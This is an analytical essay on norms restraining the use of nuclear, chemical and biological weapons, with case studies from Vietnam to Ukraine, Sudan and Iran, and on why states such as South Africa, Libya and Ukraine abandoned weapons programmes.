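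Vietnam is better evidence for Tannenwald's argument. The United States lost the war without using nuclear weapons, although the Joint Chiefs had argued in 1964 that such weapons would be far more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese attack. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk privately opposed ever using nuclear weapons first, though Rusk may have made an exception for a massive Soviet invasion of western Europe. Publicly, the United States threatened first use. A White House memo of September 1967 listed seven ways to speed up the war and called the last, creating a wasteland with small nuclear weapons, "virtually unthinkable".

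In 1965, the weapons physicist Samuel Cohen gave a talk at the State Department about hypothetical weapons in which a nuclear explosion would propel metal or conventional explosives, so that the target would suffer only conventional damage. In one version, the nuclear explosion would take place in the United States. His audience still opposed every version. This is about as close as this history gets to a controlled experiment, because Cohen had removed most of the harm but kept the word "nuclear". But his account may be biased, since he was frustrated at failing to win support for his ideas, and his critics might reasonably have feared that even a harmless nuclear explosion in war would make the next one easier.

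President Nixon seems not to have shared the nuclear taboo. In 1969 his staff planned Operation Duck Hook, a huge attack on North Vietnam that might have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. He cancelled it after mass protests against the war. Tannenwald concludes that other people's abhorrence of nuclear weapons restrained him, and that he would probably have used small ones if he could have done so secretly.

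Fear of escalation complicates the case, since officials worried about a war with China, which tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964. But McGeorge Bundy, who advised Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply had mattered very little. McNamara said in 1997 that nuclear weapons had been neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable, and that world opinion had nothing to do with it. Nobody can tell whether the military or the moral reason would have been enough alone. The views of McNamara and Rusk are consistent with a taboo, while those of Eisenhower and Nixon are consistent with a tradition. A norm that depends so much on who holds office could weaken quickly after an election.

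### When conventional weapons work better

In 1967 four physicists from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, studied what small nuclear weapons could do in Southeast Asia. They calculated that replacing the conventional bombing of North Vietnam would take about 3,000 nuclear weapons a year. Enemy troops were poor targets because they moved in small groups under forest cover. If the Soviet Union or China ever supplied the guerrillas with nuclear weapons, American ports and air bases would be excellent targets. The physicists concluded that nuclear weapons offered no decisive advantage. They kept to military arguments, though one of them, Freeman Dyson, later said that they began the study after hearing someone close to the Pentagon suggest using a nuclear weapon now and then to keep the enemy guessing.

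In the decision rule from the first section, doubtful usefulness means a low chance of success (p) or a good alternative (V). Commanders want to know what a weapon will do and when, but the effect of gas depends on the weather, and a disease takes days to make anyone ill. A guided conventional bomb can destroy a bridge at a chosen time and causes much less diplomatic trouble.

Tannenwald replies that good conventional alternatives exist partly because leaders found nuclear weapons unacceptable and funded other weapons instead. This is plausible, although armies would have wanted accurate bombs anyway. Iraq's early use of gas against Iranian breakthroughs suggests that restraint is weakest when a government is losing.

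### What the public would accept

Nixon's case raises the question of whether the public would actually object. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, tested this with a survey experiment on a national sample of several hundred American adults. Participants read an invented news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, which the United States could attack with conventional or nuclear weapons. The nuclear strike always had a 90 percent chance of success, but the researchers randomly varied the chance given for the conventional strike. About 19 percent of participants preferred the nuclear strike when the conventional strike also had a 90 percent chance, about 39 percent when it had a 70 percent chance, and just over half when it had a 45 percent chance.

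Press, Sagan and Valentino concluded that the American public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them mostly by military usefulness. Four in five people avoided the nuclear option when it offered no advantage, which shows some aversion. But that aversion disappeared for half the population when the conventional option got worse, which should not happen with a taboo.

Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave another national sample a much harsher choice in 2015, reported in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In their scenario, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can press on and lose about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering. About 56 percent preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 percent did when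 it would kill two million. In a version with a conventional air attack that would kill 100,000 civilians, about 67 percent preferred the attack. The gap between the two attacks that killed 100,000 people is not large, at roughly 11 points, and is a fair estimate of how much the word "nuclear" mattered to these participants.

Later experiments had more mixed results. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran similar surveys in Britain, France and Israel for *Kettles of Hawks* (2022) and also found considerable support for nuclear use. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran experiment in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) and found that support fell when participants were prompted to think about the laws of war. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found in *Still Taboo?* (2021) that vivid information about what nuclear weapons do to people also reduced support. A president considering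 a real strike would hear at length about both the law and the human effects from lawyers, allies and television.

The strongest objection to the surveys is that voters don't decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Survey participants learn of the crisis a few minutes before answering and aren't responsible for what follows. Reid Pauly, in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), examined wargames that American officials and officers had played during the Cold War, and found the players much more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the surveys suggest. The players didn't face real consequences either, but they had the background of people who advise presidents. The surveys are therefore weak evidence of whether leaders feel a taboo. Public opinion restrained Nixon in 1969, but the surveys suggest that it could not be relied on to restrain a leader who feels no taboo, especially if the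 alternative were heavy American losses.

### Harm to one's own side

At Loos in September 1915, the British released chlorine gas and the wind carried some of it back into their own trenches, injuring more than 2,000 of their soldiers. Gas disperses, so such blowback is usually local and brief, but a contagious disease can keep spreading. In 1942 the Japanese army spread cholera and other diseases in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, and its own troops then entered the area. A captured Japanese soldier later said that more than 1,700 of them had died. There is little other evidence for that figure, but the danger is plausible. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so an attacker has much less reason to fear that it will spread to their own side.

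The unreliability of biological weapons restrains states, as does the risk of contagion. CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), a report from a Washington think tank, judged that states were unlikely to attempt large biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. The Soviet Union still built an enormous biological arsenal, so fear of blowback evidently does not stop a government from preparing for such an attack.

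A vaccine for the attacker's own side would weaken this restraint. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a contagious weapon has a 0.5 chance of achieving something the attacker values at 100, and that the attacker fears no punishment but expects 80 in harm from blowback. The attack is then worth 50 − 80 = −30. A vaccine that prevents nine-tenths of the harm reduces it to 8 and makes the attack worth 42. The attacker would still prefer a conventional offensive worth 50, but blowback would no longer be the reason.

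Such a vaccine would be difficult to rely on. Vaccinating an army is easier than vaccinating a country, but an army would be much less effective if soldiers' families were sick at home. A national vaccination campaign against a rare disease would attract attention, though the government could call it defensive, and outsiders would see no difference. Vaccines seldom protect everyone, and a spreading virus can evolve to evade them. Allies and trading partners would also be unprotected unless the attacker warned them.

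A more selective agent would remove some of the danger to the attacker without a vaccination campaign. For example, an agent that affected only a crop the attacker doesn't grow would pose little direct risk to the attacker's food supply. CNAS warns that more precise biological weapons, which AI might one day help advanced states design, could dramatically change states' incentives to use them. It calls such capabilities speculative and doubts that all the technical problems can be solved. A government would also have to trust that the weapon was selective before using it, and a mistake could be irreversible.

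### The chemical weapons taboo

In 1899, governments agreed at The Hague not to use projectiles designed only to spread asphyxiating gas, before any army had an effective one. People denounced crossbows, firearms and submarines as dishonourable or barbaric and then got used to them, but gas remained disreputable even after armies had used it throughout the First World War. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price doubts that the cruelty of gas compared with explosives, or its lack of usefulness, made this inevitable. He argues that the early ban gave critics something to appeal to, and that governments came to treat avoiding gas as part of being civilised. Linking restraint to civilisation also made it easier to use gas against people whom the user considered uncivilised, as Italy did in Ethiopia.

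Price's account would be stronger if states had held back from using gas when it would have been useful and the enemy could hardly have retaliated. The Pacific war comes close to such a case. In 1943 Roosevelt said that civilised opinion had outlawed such weapons and promised not to use them first. Early in 1945 American planners considered gassing the Japanese garrison on Iwo Jima, which was dug into tunnels and could not have retaliated on any scale. The Americans attacked without gas and lost nearly 7,000 men. But by that summer senior officers were discussing gas for an invasion of Japan, and the Korean plan of 1953 began with mustard gas. The norm was weaker, at least in Washington, than Price's history might suggest.

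Tear gas shows how the limits of the norm against chemical weapons have moved. American forces used large quantities of CS, a kind of tear gas, in Vietnam, partly to drive enemy soldiers out of tunnels and bunkers. The US government openly defended this, arguing that the Geneva Protocol did not cover tear gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 settled the argument by banning riot-control agents as a method of warfare while letting police use them.

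### Tear gas in Ukraine

Ukraine accuses Russia of using gas in much the same way, to force soldiers out of trenches and then shoot them. *Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirms Russia's use of chemical weapons* (Shumilin, 2025) reported a Ukrainian count of 6,129 incidents between February 2023 and February 2025. By November 2026 Ukraine claimed more than 14,000 since 2022. Both figures come from one side in the war. The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a more harmful choking agent used in the First World War.

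The OPCW has found less than that headline claims. The March 2026 *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* said that three missions had confirmed CS gas in battlefield samples from Ukraine. The missions did not establish who had released it. The OPCW has arrangements for naming perpetrators only in Syria, and member states would have to decide to create them elsewhere. The Director-General also said that allegations against both sides were increasing. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* described the reports as confirming multiple violations. That description adds an inference about how the gas got there, which is reasonable given where the samples came from. TASS's *Russia to study OPCW report on alleged detection of toxic substances* reported that Ukraine alone had collected the samples in the third case,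 and that Russian diplomats complained that the OPCW had no mandate to investigate there and was ignoring Russian evidence.

In November 2026, Ukraine published its own attribution of a single attack on 20 September 2024. Investigators concluded that a Russian drone had dropped a grenade containing CS, a tear gas, on a Ukrainian position. They used a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel and traced that type of grenade to a Russian state factory and a military arsenal, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*. Two OPCW-designated laboratories confirmed the presence of CS. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) calls this the first investigation to connect the gas to the Russian military. The OPCW helped and said that the procedures met its standards, but the conclusion about Russia is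 Ukraine's. Russia's envoy called the Telegram post a fabrication, according to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026).

### Chlorine in Sudan

The evidence about Sudan is less developed. In April 2025 the United States determined that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, during its war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. It has since imposed two rounds of sanctions, and it has publicly identified the agent as chlorine. The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026) reports that the United States wants unrestricted inspections. Sudan denies the accusation and has set up its own committee to investigate, but the United States does not accept this as a substitute for outside inspectors.

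Eight Sudanese witnesses told a team of former OPCW officials about breathing difficulties, strange smells and irritated eyes. Two of them described barrel-like objects and a military aircraft over the Al-Jaili oil refinery in September 2024, after which about 20 workers fell ill. The team, which did not speak for the OPCW, found the accounts of exposure credible but did not conclude that anyone had used chemical weapons, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026).

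The OPCW itself has made no finding, and it can't investigate such a case on its own initiative. On 24 November 2026 its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said it still lacked sufficiently detailed information, according to The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026). The same day, Sudan was not among the five African states elected to the Executive Council for the term that begins in May 2027. The Leader treats this as a setback for Sudan, but Rwanda, which faces no such accusation, also lost its place.

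If Sudan's army used chlorine, as the United States alleges, it chose a weapon that kills few people. Anneleen van der Meer, a chemical weapons researcher interviewed in allAfrica's *Sudan's Military Is Accused of Using Chlorine Bombs*, says chlorine is rarely lethal because its delivery is so imprecise. It causes panic and drives people into the open, and it evaporates quickly in hot weather, which makes its use harder to prove.

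### Whether denial strengthens a norm

Russia and Sudan both deny using chemical weapons, and neither claims a right to use them. Sudan told the OPCW in July 2025 that it rejects chemical weapons on principle, and Russia accuses Ukraine of making and using them. Lawyers can argue that these denials support the ban. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a state which breaks a rule but defends itself by appealing to exceptions within the rule confirms it. Denial confirms the rule more strongly, because the accused government accepts that the act would be wrong if it had happened. By that measure, the ban on tear gas in war is stronger than it was in the 1960s, when the United States defended using it.

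But a government facing sanctions would deny an attack whether or not it believed in the norm, and the denial does not help the soldiers who were gassed. If even a fraction of the 14,000 incidents Ukraine has reported took place, Russian units use CS routinely, and the practice can continue despite official denials. Other armies can see that CS works and that the penalties for using it are bearable.

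Other governments' reactions are probably a better guide than the denials. Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* reported that 34 of the OPCW's 193 member states, along with the European Union, joined a protest in November 2026. Many of the rest may have stayed silent for reasons unrelated to gas, such as trade with Russia, but silence makes the next violation less risky. So far, the evidence points to the norm eroding for the less lethal weapons, tear gas and chlorine, when the user can plausibly deny everything. The OPCW has not found nerve agent or mustard gas on the battlefield in either war. Norms may partly explain that, although an army that can clear a trench with tear gas and a drone has little military need for sarin.

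## Why governments abandon weapons programmes

A government that has sarin or nuclear warheads has to keep deciding not to use them. Many governments have avoided that decision by ending a weapons programme before it produced anything, and a few have destroyed weapons they already had. Scheinman (2021), a former American non-proliferation official, recalls predictions from the 1960s that 20 to 25 states might soon have nuclear weapons, but only nine have them today.

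Some governments abandon a weapon because they decide it adds little to their security, especially if they already have a more useful one. Others give it up because an ally they depend on promises protection or threatens to withdraw it. A country can also lose trade, loans and standing over a secret programme, and new leaders may not want the weapons their predecessors sought. Occasionally another country destroys the programme by force. Most cases involve more than one of these pressures, so historians still disagree about the causes of nearly all of them.

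### How many states stopped

Ariel Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002) gives the usual definition of nuclear reversal, in which a state starts working towards nuclear weapons and later turns back, even if it keeps some ambition to have them. Some governments turn back only part of the way and keep the ability to build a bomb fairly quickly. This is known as hedging, which Levite discussed again in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (2019).

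Using Levite's definition, Müller and Schmidt (2023), in *Малоизвестная история ядерного разворота* ("The little-known history of nuclear reversal"), counted 37 states that engaged in nuclear weapons activity between 1945 and 2005. By 2005, 26 had stopped, nine of them between 1991 and 1995. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, found that 31 states had at least explored a programme, 17 had launched one and 10 had acquired deliverable weapons. A copy of Bleek's summary on another institute's website gives 16 programmes instead of 17, with no explanation.

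Müller and Schmidt's total is higher mainly because they count any state that seriously considered the bomb. They include Canada, which took part in the wartime Manhattan Project, and Chile, for which they admit the evidence is circumstantial. They also include Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet weapons. By their count, seven in ten of the states that took an interest in nuclear weapons had stopped by 2005. But Bleek lists 17 states that launched a programme, of which 10 got the bomb and only South Africa later gave it up. Governments that had started building nuclear weapons were much less likely to turn back than those that had only considered them.

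It can be hard to tell when a programme ended. Sweden officially stopped designing nuclear weapons in the mid-1960s, but its defence research institute continued much the same work as research into protection against a nuclear attack. The institute stopped only after Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in August 1968. The treaty lets five nuclear powers keep their weapons for now, and every other member promises not to acquire any.

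These choices also affect the explanations. Müller and Schmidt complained that two earlier statistical studies had left out allied countries that explored the bomb anyway, such as Italy and West Germany, and countries that stopped after the NPT came into force in 1970. These omissions overstated the effect of alliances and understated that of the treaty. Müller and Schmidt concluded that the treaty and democracy together were enough to stop a programme, unless it was already well established in the country's bureaucracy. That may be too confident, because many countries became democratic as the Cold War ended, when several of them also faced less danger. According to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, Mattiacci and Jones found that the treaty system discourages states from starting a programme but makes those that already have one less likely to stop. They also found that governments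 give up a programme more readily if they could restart it later.

Researchers also disagree about what outsiders should do. In *Delaying Doomsday*, Mehta (2020) found that rewards and sanctions together work best when backed by the threat of military force. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool for the Job*, compared policies from 1945 to 2012 and found that lasting cooperation was the most effective, while coercion often made a government more determined. In a review of Mehta's book, Vivek Thangam objected that she recorded sanctions only as present or absent, and that the threat of attack is part of why states want the bomb. Judging coercion by its record can also mislead, because governments save their harshest measures for the most determined opponents, where those measures would often fail even if nothing else would have done better.

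### The American biological programme

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence, though no treaty required this and no enemy had demanded it. The country had been developing such weapons since the Second World War, and large field trials in the 1960s had suggested they could work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option. Nixon overruled them, extended the decision to toxins in February 1970, and had the stocks destroyed by 1973.

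The government's internal review had found that the effects of biological weapons were slow and uncertain, and that the United States did not need them to deter a biological attack. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the country would respond to such an attack with nuclear weapons. Scientific advisers added that the United States had little to gain from proving that a cheap weapon could kill as many people as a nuclear one, because poorer countries might then copy it. Nixon also wanted to calm public anger about chemical weapons, which had grown after nerve agent from an army testing ground apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968.

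When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, he gave up a weapon that probably worked but added little to an arsenal of thousands of nuclear warheads. A government without nuclear weapons could decide from the same evidence to keep its biological weapons.

### A treaty without inspectors

Nixon's decision made it easier to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. The Soviet Union was among the first to sign, and it then built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

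In the early 1970s the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical business but did secret military work. At its height the whole Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

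The convention had no inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government had long opposed inspections on its territory, and the United States did not insist on them, partly because American officials thought biological weapons were of so little use that cheating would hardly matter. The chance of being identified and punished, which is a in the first section's decision rule, was therefore very low. Even a large loss from punishment, L, does little to deter a government that doesn't expect to be caught.

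Soviet leaders wanted biological weapons partly because their biologists told them that genetic engineering would make the weapons much more useful. The argument brought the scientists money and laboratories. Many officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that American intelligence encouraged this belief in the 1960s by feeding Moscow false information about secret weapons work. The convention provided no inspectors who could check, so cheating may have looked prudent to the Soviets as well as safe.

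Biological weapons programmes are harder to inspect than nuclear ones, because inspectors can weigh and account for nuclear material. A factory can make vaccines and biological weapons with much of the same equipment, and even a small stock can matter because microbes multiply. Inspections would probably still have helped. When British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, they concluded within days that the Soviet programme was offensive. Negotiators later spent years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Russia denies American claims that it has an offensive programme today.

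### Pressure from an ally

South Korea and Taiwan both had reason to want the bomb because they faced a much larger enemy. They also depended on the United States for protection, which gave Washington a way to stop them.

In 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from South Korea, and President Park Chung-hee soon began secret work on nuclear weapons. His government arranged to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium. American officials warned that the deal would endanger the whole security relationship and loans for nuclear power stations. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

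The issue returned when President Carter announced that he would withdraw the remaining American ground troops from South Korea. *Atomic Assurance*, a book about alliances and proliferation, describes a meeting in mid-1977 at which the American ambassador in Seoul discussed how to prevent South Korean work on nuclear weapons. A nuclear scientist at the meeting suggested that American nuclear protection would help. Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979.

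Taiwan abandoned sensitive nuclear work under American pressure in the 1970s, then resumed some of it. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States. American officials used his information to force Taiwan to shut down its largest research reactor. Scheinman cites South Korea and Taiwan as cases in which American pressure had an unusually large effect. In a collection edited by Spies and Jansson (2012), Gene Gerzhoy calls this kind of pressure alliance coercion.

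Such pressure works best on a government that cannot replace its ally. Pakistan also received American aid, but the United States stopped pressing hard once it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. By the time the United States cut off aid again in 1990, Pakistan could build a bomb. Levite gave the United States most of the credit for the slow spread of nuclear weapons. Müller and Schmidt partly agreed, particularly about East Asia, but pointed out that American threats or policies had also pushed China, India, North Korea, Iraq and Iran towards the bomb.

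### Argentina, Brazil and South Africa

Argentina and Brazil, long-standing rivals, both secretly developed ways to enrich uranium while under military rule. Civilians took power in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and the two presidents began to cooperate on nuclear matters in November 1985. Scientists and officials from each country started visiting the other's secret plants. In September 1990 President Collor closed a deep shaft that Brazil's armed forces had apparently dug for a nuclear test.

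In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, also inspects both countries. Each government could therefore abandon its weapons programme without relying on the other's word, an assurance that members of the Biological Weapons Convention never had. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

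Argentina may not have had a weapons programme to abandon. The political scientist Jacques Hymans studied Argentine government records and concluded that it had not sought the bomb. Müller and Schmidt found this hard to believe of a military government that invaded the Falkland Islands, and noted that Hymans had seen only selected documents. Their suspicion is reasonable, but weaker evidence than a document would be. Even if Hymans is right, the inspections removed a fear that could have driven both countries to build weapons.

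South Africa's white-minority government built six nuclear devices in the 1970s and 1980s and had started on a seventh. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon ordered an end to the programme. Workers had taken the devices apart by the time South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, but de Klerk told the public about them only in March 1993. IAEA inspectors examined the records and the nuclear material and found no sign that anything was missing.

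De Klerk said that South Africa no longer needed the weapons because Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was becoming independent and the Cold War was ending. Levite accepted a more cynical explanation, that de Klerk wanted to keep the bomb from a future black-majority government. Müller and Schmidt reject this. They argue that he mostly wanted South Africa to regain international respect, and that some white South Africans with racist views wanted to keep the nuclear option. Their second point doesn't fully answer the cynical explanation, since de Klerk may not have agreed with those people. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* (2021) notes that the military, the intelligence services and the arms industry resisted the decision in private. They had little public support because the government had never admitted that the weapons existed.

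### Ukraine's inherited warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile. It had about 1,900 strategic warheads, as well as smaller tactical ones that went back to Russia by May 1992, but Moscow controlled the launch codes. HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank, says Ukraine lacked operational control but could have used what it had to develop an independent nuclear programme. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* says Ukraine could eventually have broken the codes, and that the tactical weapons did not need codes.

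The weapons Ukraine gave up therefore had some value, but they were less useful than a working arsenal. Keeping them would have meant maintaining ageing warheads during an economic collapse, against the wishes of both Russia and the United States. A senior Ukrainian official said that joining the NPT would give Ukraine "a kind of passport to the international community of civilized nations". The country also got money and fuel for its nuclear power stations.

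In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Kazakhstan and Belarus received similar promises. Diplomats chose the word "assurances" for these promises because nobody had agreed to fight for Ukraine. The last nuclear warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in February 2022.

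### Libya's bargain

Colonel Gaddafi's Libya had wanted nuclear weapons for decades but had not come close to building one. It bought equipment and weapon designs from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but much of the equipment was still in boxes when inspectors saw it. Libya also had chemical weapons. On 19 December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, it announced that it would give up both programmes.

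Libya probably gave up its weapons programmes mainly to regain trade and international standing, though fear may have determined the timing. It first raised the subject of its weapons with American officials in 1999, when it was trying to escape sanctions imposed over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland. American officials instead credited the invasion of Iraq, which began around the time Libya opened the talks that led to the deal. In October 2003 Western governments also intercepted a ship carrying nuclear equipment to Libya, which showed Gaddafi how much they knew. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004, and Western oil companies returned.

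### Destroying a programme by force

Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, but South Africa, Argentina, Brazil and Sweden gave up their nuclear weapons programmes without being attacked or threatened with attack. South Korea and Taiwan gave theirs up under pressure from the United States, which protected them and never threatened to bomb them. These cases contradict *Diplomacy Has Never Prevented Nuclear Proliferation*, a 2025 article by the Israeli think tank JISS, which claims that only force or the threat of force has stopped states from acquiring nuclear weapons.

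Force also had mixed results. After the 1981 strike, Iraq began a larger and better-hidden effort to make material for a bomb. Inspectors ended that programme after Iraq had lost the 1991 Gulf War, while it was under heavy sanctions. Petrovics writes that Syria also redoubled its efforts after the 2007 strike, but no second Syrian reactor has come to light, and the country was at war from 2011.

### Why nobody believed Iraq

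In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and let inspectors supervise their destruction. Iraq declared some of them, then secretly destroyed much of the rest that summer without keeping full records. Saddam Hussein's government apparently hoped to avoid punishment for having the weapons and to conceal how far its programmes had advanced.

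This made later honesty very difficult, because each admission also revealed an earlier lie. Until July 1995 Iraq denied having had an offensive biological programme, and it handed over a large collection of documents only after Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected the following month. Kamel told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. Many foreign officials believed what he said about the programmes but not this claim.

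Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foreign government thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Iraq is hiding weapons. Inspectors search and find nothing. Such a search would miss real weapons 70 percent of the time, and would always find nothing if there were none. The government should now put the chance at (0.9 × 0.7) ÷ (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1), or 86 percent, only slightly lower than before. If the inspectors would miss real weapons only 10 percent of the time, the figure would fall to 47 percent. Complete records of the weapons' destruction would have helped Iraq in the same way, by giving inspectors something to check.

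Saddam also had a reason to leave some doubt. After his capture he told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the United States. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi records, found that he also had trouble making his officials cooperate with inspectors after years of orders to hide things. American-led forces invaded in March 2003, and their inspectors found no stockpiles. Saddam's doubtful record made the invasion much easier to justify, though better evidence of disarmament might not have saved him, since some members of the Bush administration wanted to remove him regardless.

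### Whether disarming is dangerous

In March 2011, as NATO aircraft bombed Gaddafi's forces, a North Korean spokesman said the 2003 deal had been a way to disarm Libya before attacking it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi the same month for handing his nuclear equipment to the West. Libyan rebels killed Gaddafi that October.

Kim Jong Un drew a similar conclusion from the American and Israeli war with Iran. In a March 2026 speech he rejected trading North Korea's weapons for economic benefits or security guarantees, according to KSL's *Kim Jong Un says North Korea's nuclear status is irreversible, threatens South*. Ripley notes in *Kim Jong Un uses Iran war to justify North Korea's decision* that Kim did not name Iran but said events had proved him right to resist American pressure and "sweet talk". Yang Moo-jin, a South Korean scholar quoted by DW, said the war had reinforced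 North Korea's long-standing argument that it needs nuclear weapons to survive.

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, five years before Gaddafi fell, so Libya gave Kim Jong Un a good argument for a policy his father had already chosen. The more serious worry is about governments that haven't decided whether to build them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2023) warned that the invasion of Ukraine might lead vulnerable states to seek either nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector.

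A ruler who doubts that other governments will keep their promises will want more in return for giving up a weapons programme. Suppose he would gain 60 from finishing a bomb and lose 40 to sanctions, a net gain of 20. Other governments promise him trade and security worth 50 if he stops. He should accept if he thinks they are more than 40 percent likely to keep their word. If Libya's example reduces his estimate to 30 percent, they would have to offer about 67. He might want even more, because a broken promise could leave him disarmed and under attack.

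Libya is the weakest of the three warnings against giving up a weapons programme. When Gaddafi gave his up in 2003, he had no bomb and no clear prospect of one, so keeping the programme might well not have protected him in 2011. In return he got seven years of trade and diplomatic recognition. NATO intervened because he was threatening to crush an uprising, which he might have faced even if he had kept the programme. But a ruler who fears his own people will not find this very reassuring, because the governments that had welcomed Gaddafi back later helped to overthrow him.

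Ukraine is a better argument for keeping nuclear weapons. Russia invaded despite having signed an explicit promise not to attack, and its nuclear threats made other countries more cautious about helping Ukraine. In 1993 the American political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons to deter such an attack. His critics replied that trying to take control of the arsenal could provoke a Russian attack before the weapons were usable, and that Ukraine would lose Western support. Nobody can know whether Ukraine would have become a secure nuclear power or fought a war with Russia in 1994 with little foreign support.

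Most countries that gave up nuclear weapons work have not been attacked since. By a rough count, foreign forces have later invaded or bombed at least four of the 26 on Müller and Schmidt's list: Iraq, Libya, Ukraine and Yugoslavia. Yugoslavia's nuclear past had no obvious connection to NATO's bombing in 1999. This count doesn't prove that disarming is safe, because many of the others had strong allies or no serious enemies. Ukraine's experience is very relevant to a country with a powerful enemy and no ally, but a country like Sweden can learn little from Libya's.

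Having the bomb does not prevent every attack either. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when it was widely believed to have nuclear weapons, and Argentina invaded the Falklands in 1982 although Britain had them. North Korea's survival is hard to attribute to the bomb alone, since the United States did not attack the country in the decades when it could shell Seoul but had no nuclear weapons.

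### Iran after the attacks

Iran had no nuclear weapons to give up. Under a 2015 agreement it enriched uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and accepted close inspection. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran then enriched some uranium to 60 percent, which is close to the roughly 90 percent used in bombs. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb. Before June 2025 the IAEA was inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily.

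That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran for 12 days. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) suggests that the bombing destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which inspectors have never seen and which was either undamaged or unfinished. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the first strikes killed Khamenei. The heavy fighting eased in April, but there is still no settlement.

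Iranian hardliners can argue that Iran was bombed even though it accepted inspectors, whereas North Korea won summits after expelling them. Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), from Iranian state media, reports that Qashqavi, a member of parliament, has questioned the treaty's relevance after the attacks. Other governments could just as easily conclude that hedging is the mistake, since Iran enriched enough uranium to alarm its enemies but did not build a weapon that could deter them. A government in that position would still need time to build one, and Israel and the United States have twice shown that they may attack during that time.

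In late November 2026 Iran was still a member of the NPT. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, had called on the authorities to discuss leaving the treaty and to review defence doctrine. Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* reported on 23 November that parliament was ready to pass a withdrawal law quickly if the leadership decided to leave. The foreign ministry said that it had received no decision to withdraw and that Iran still considered itself bound by the treaty, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

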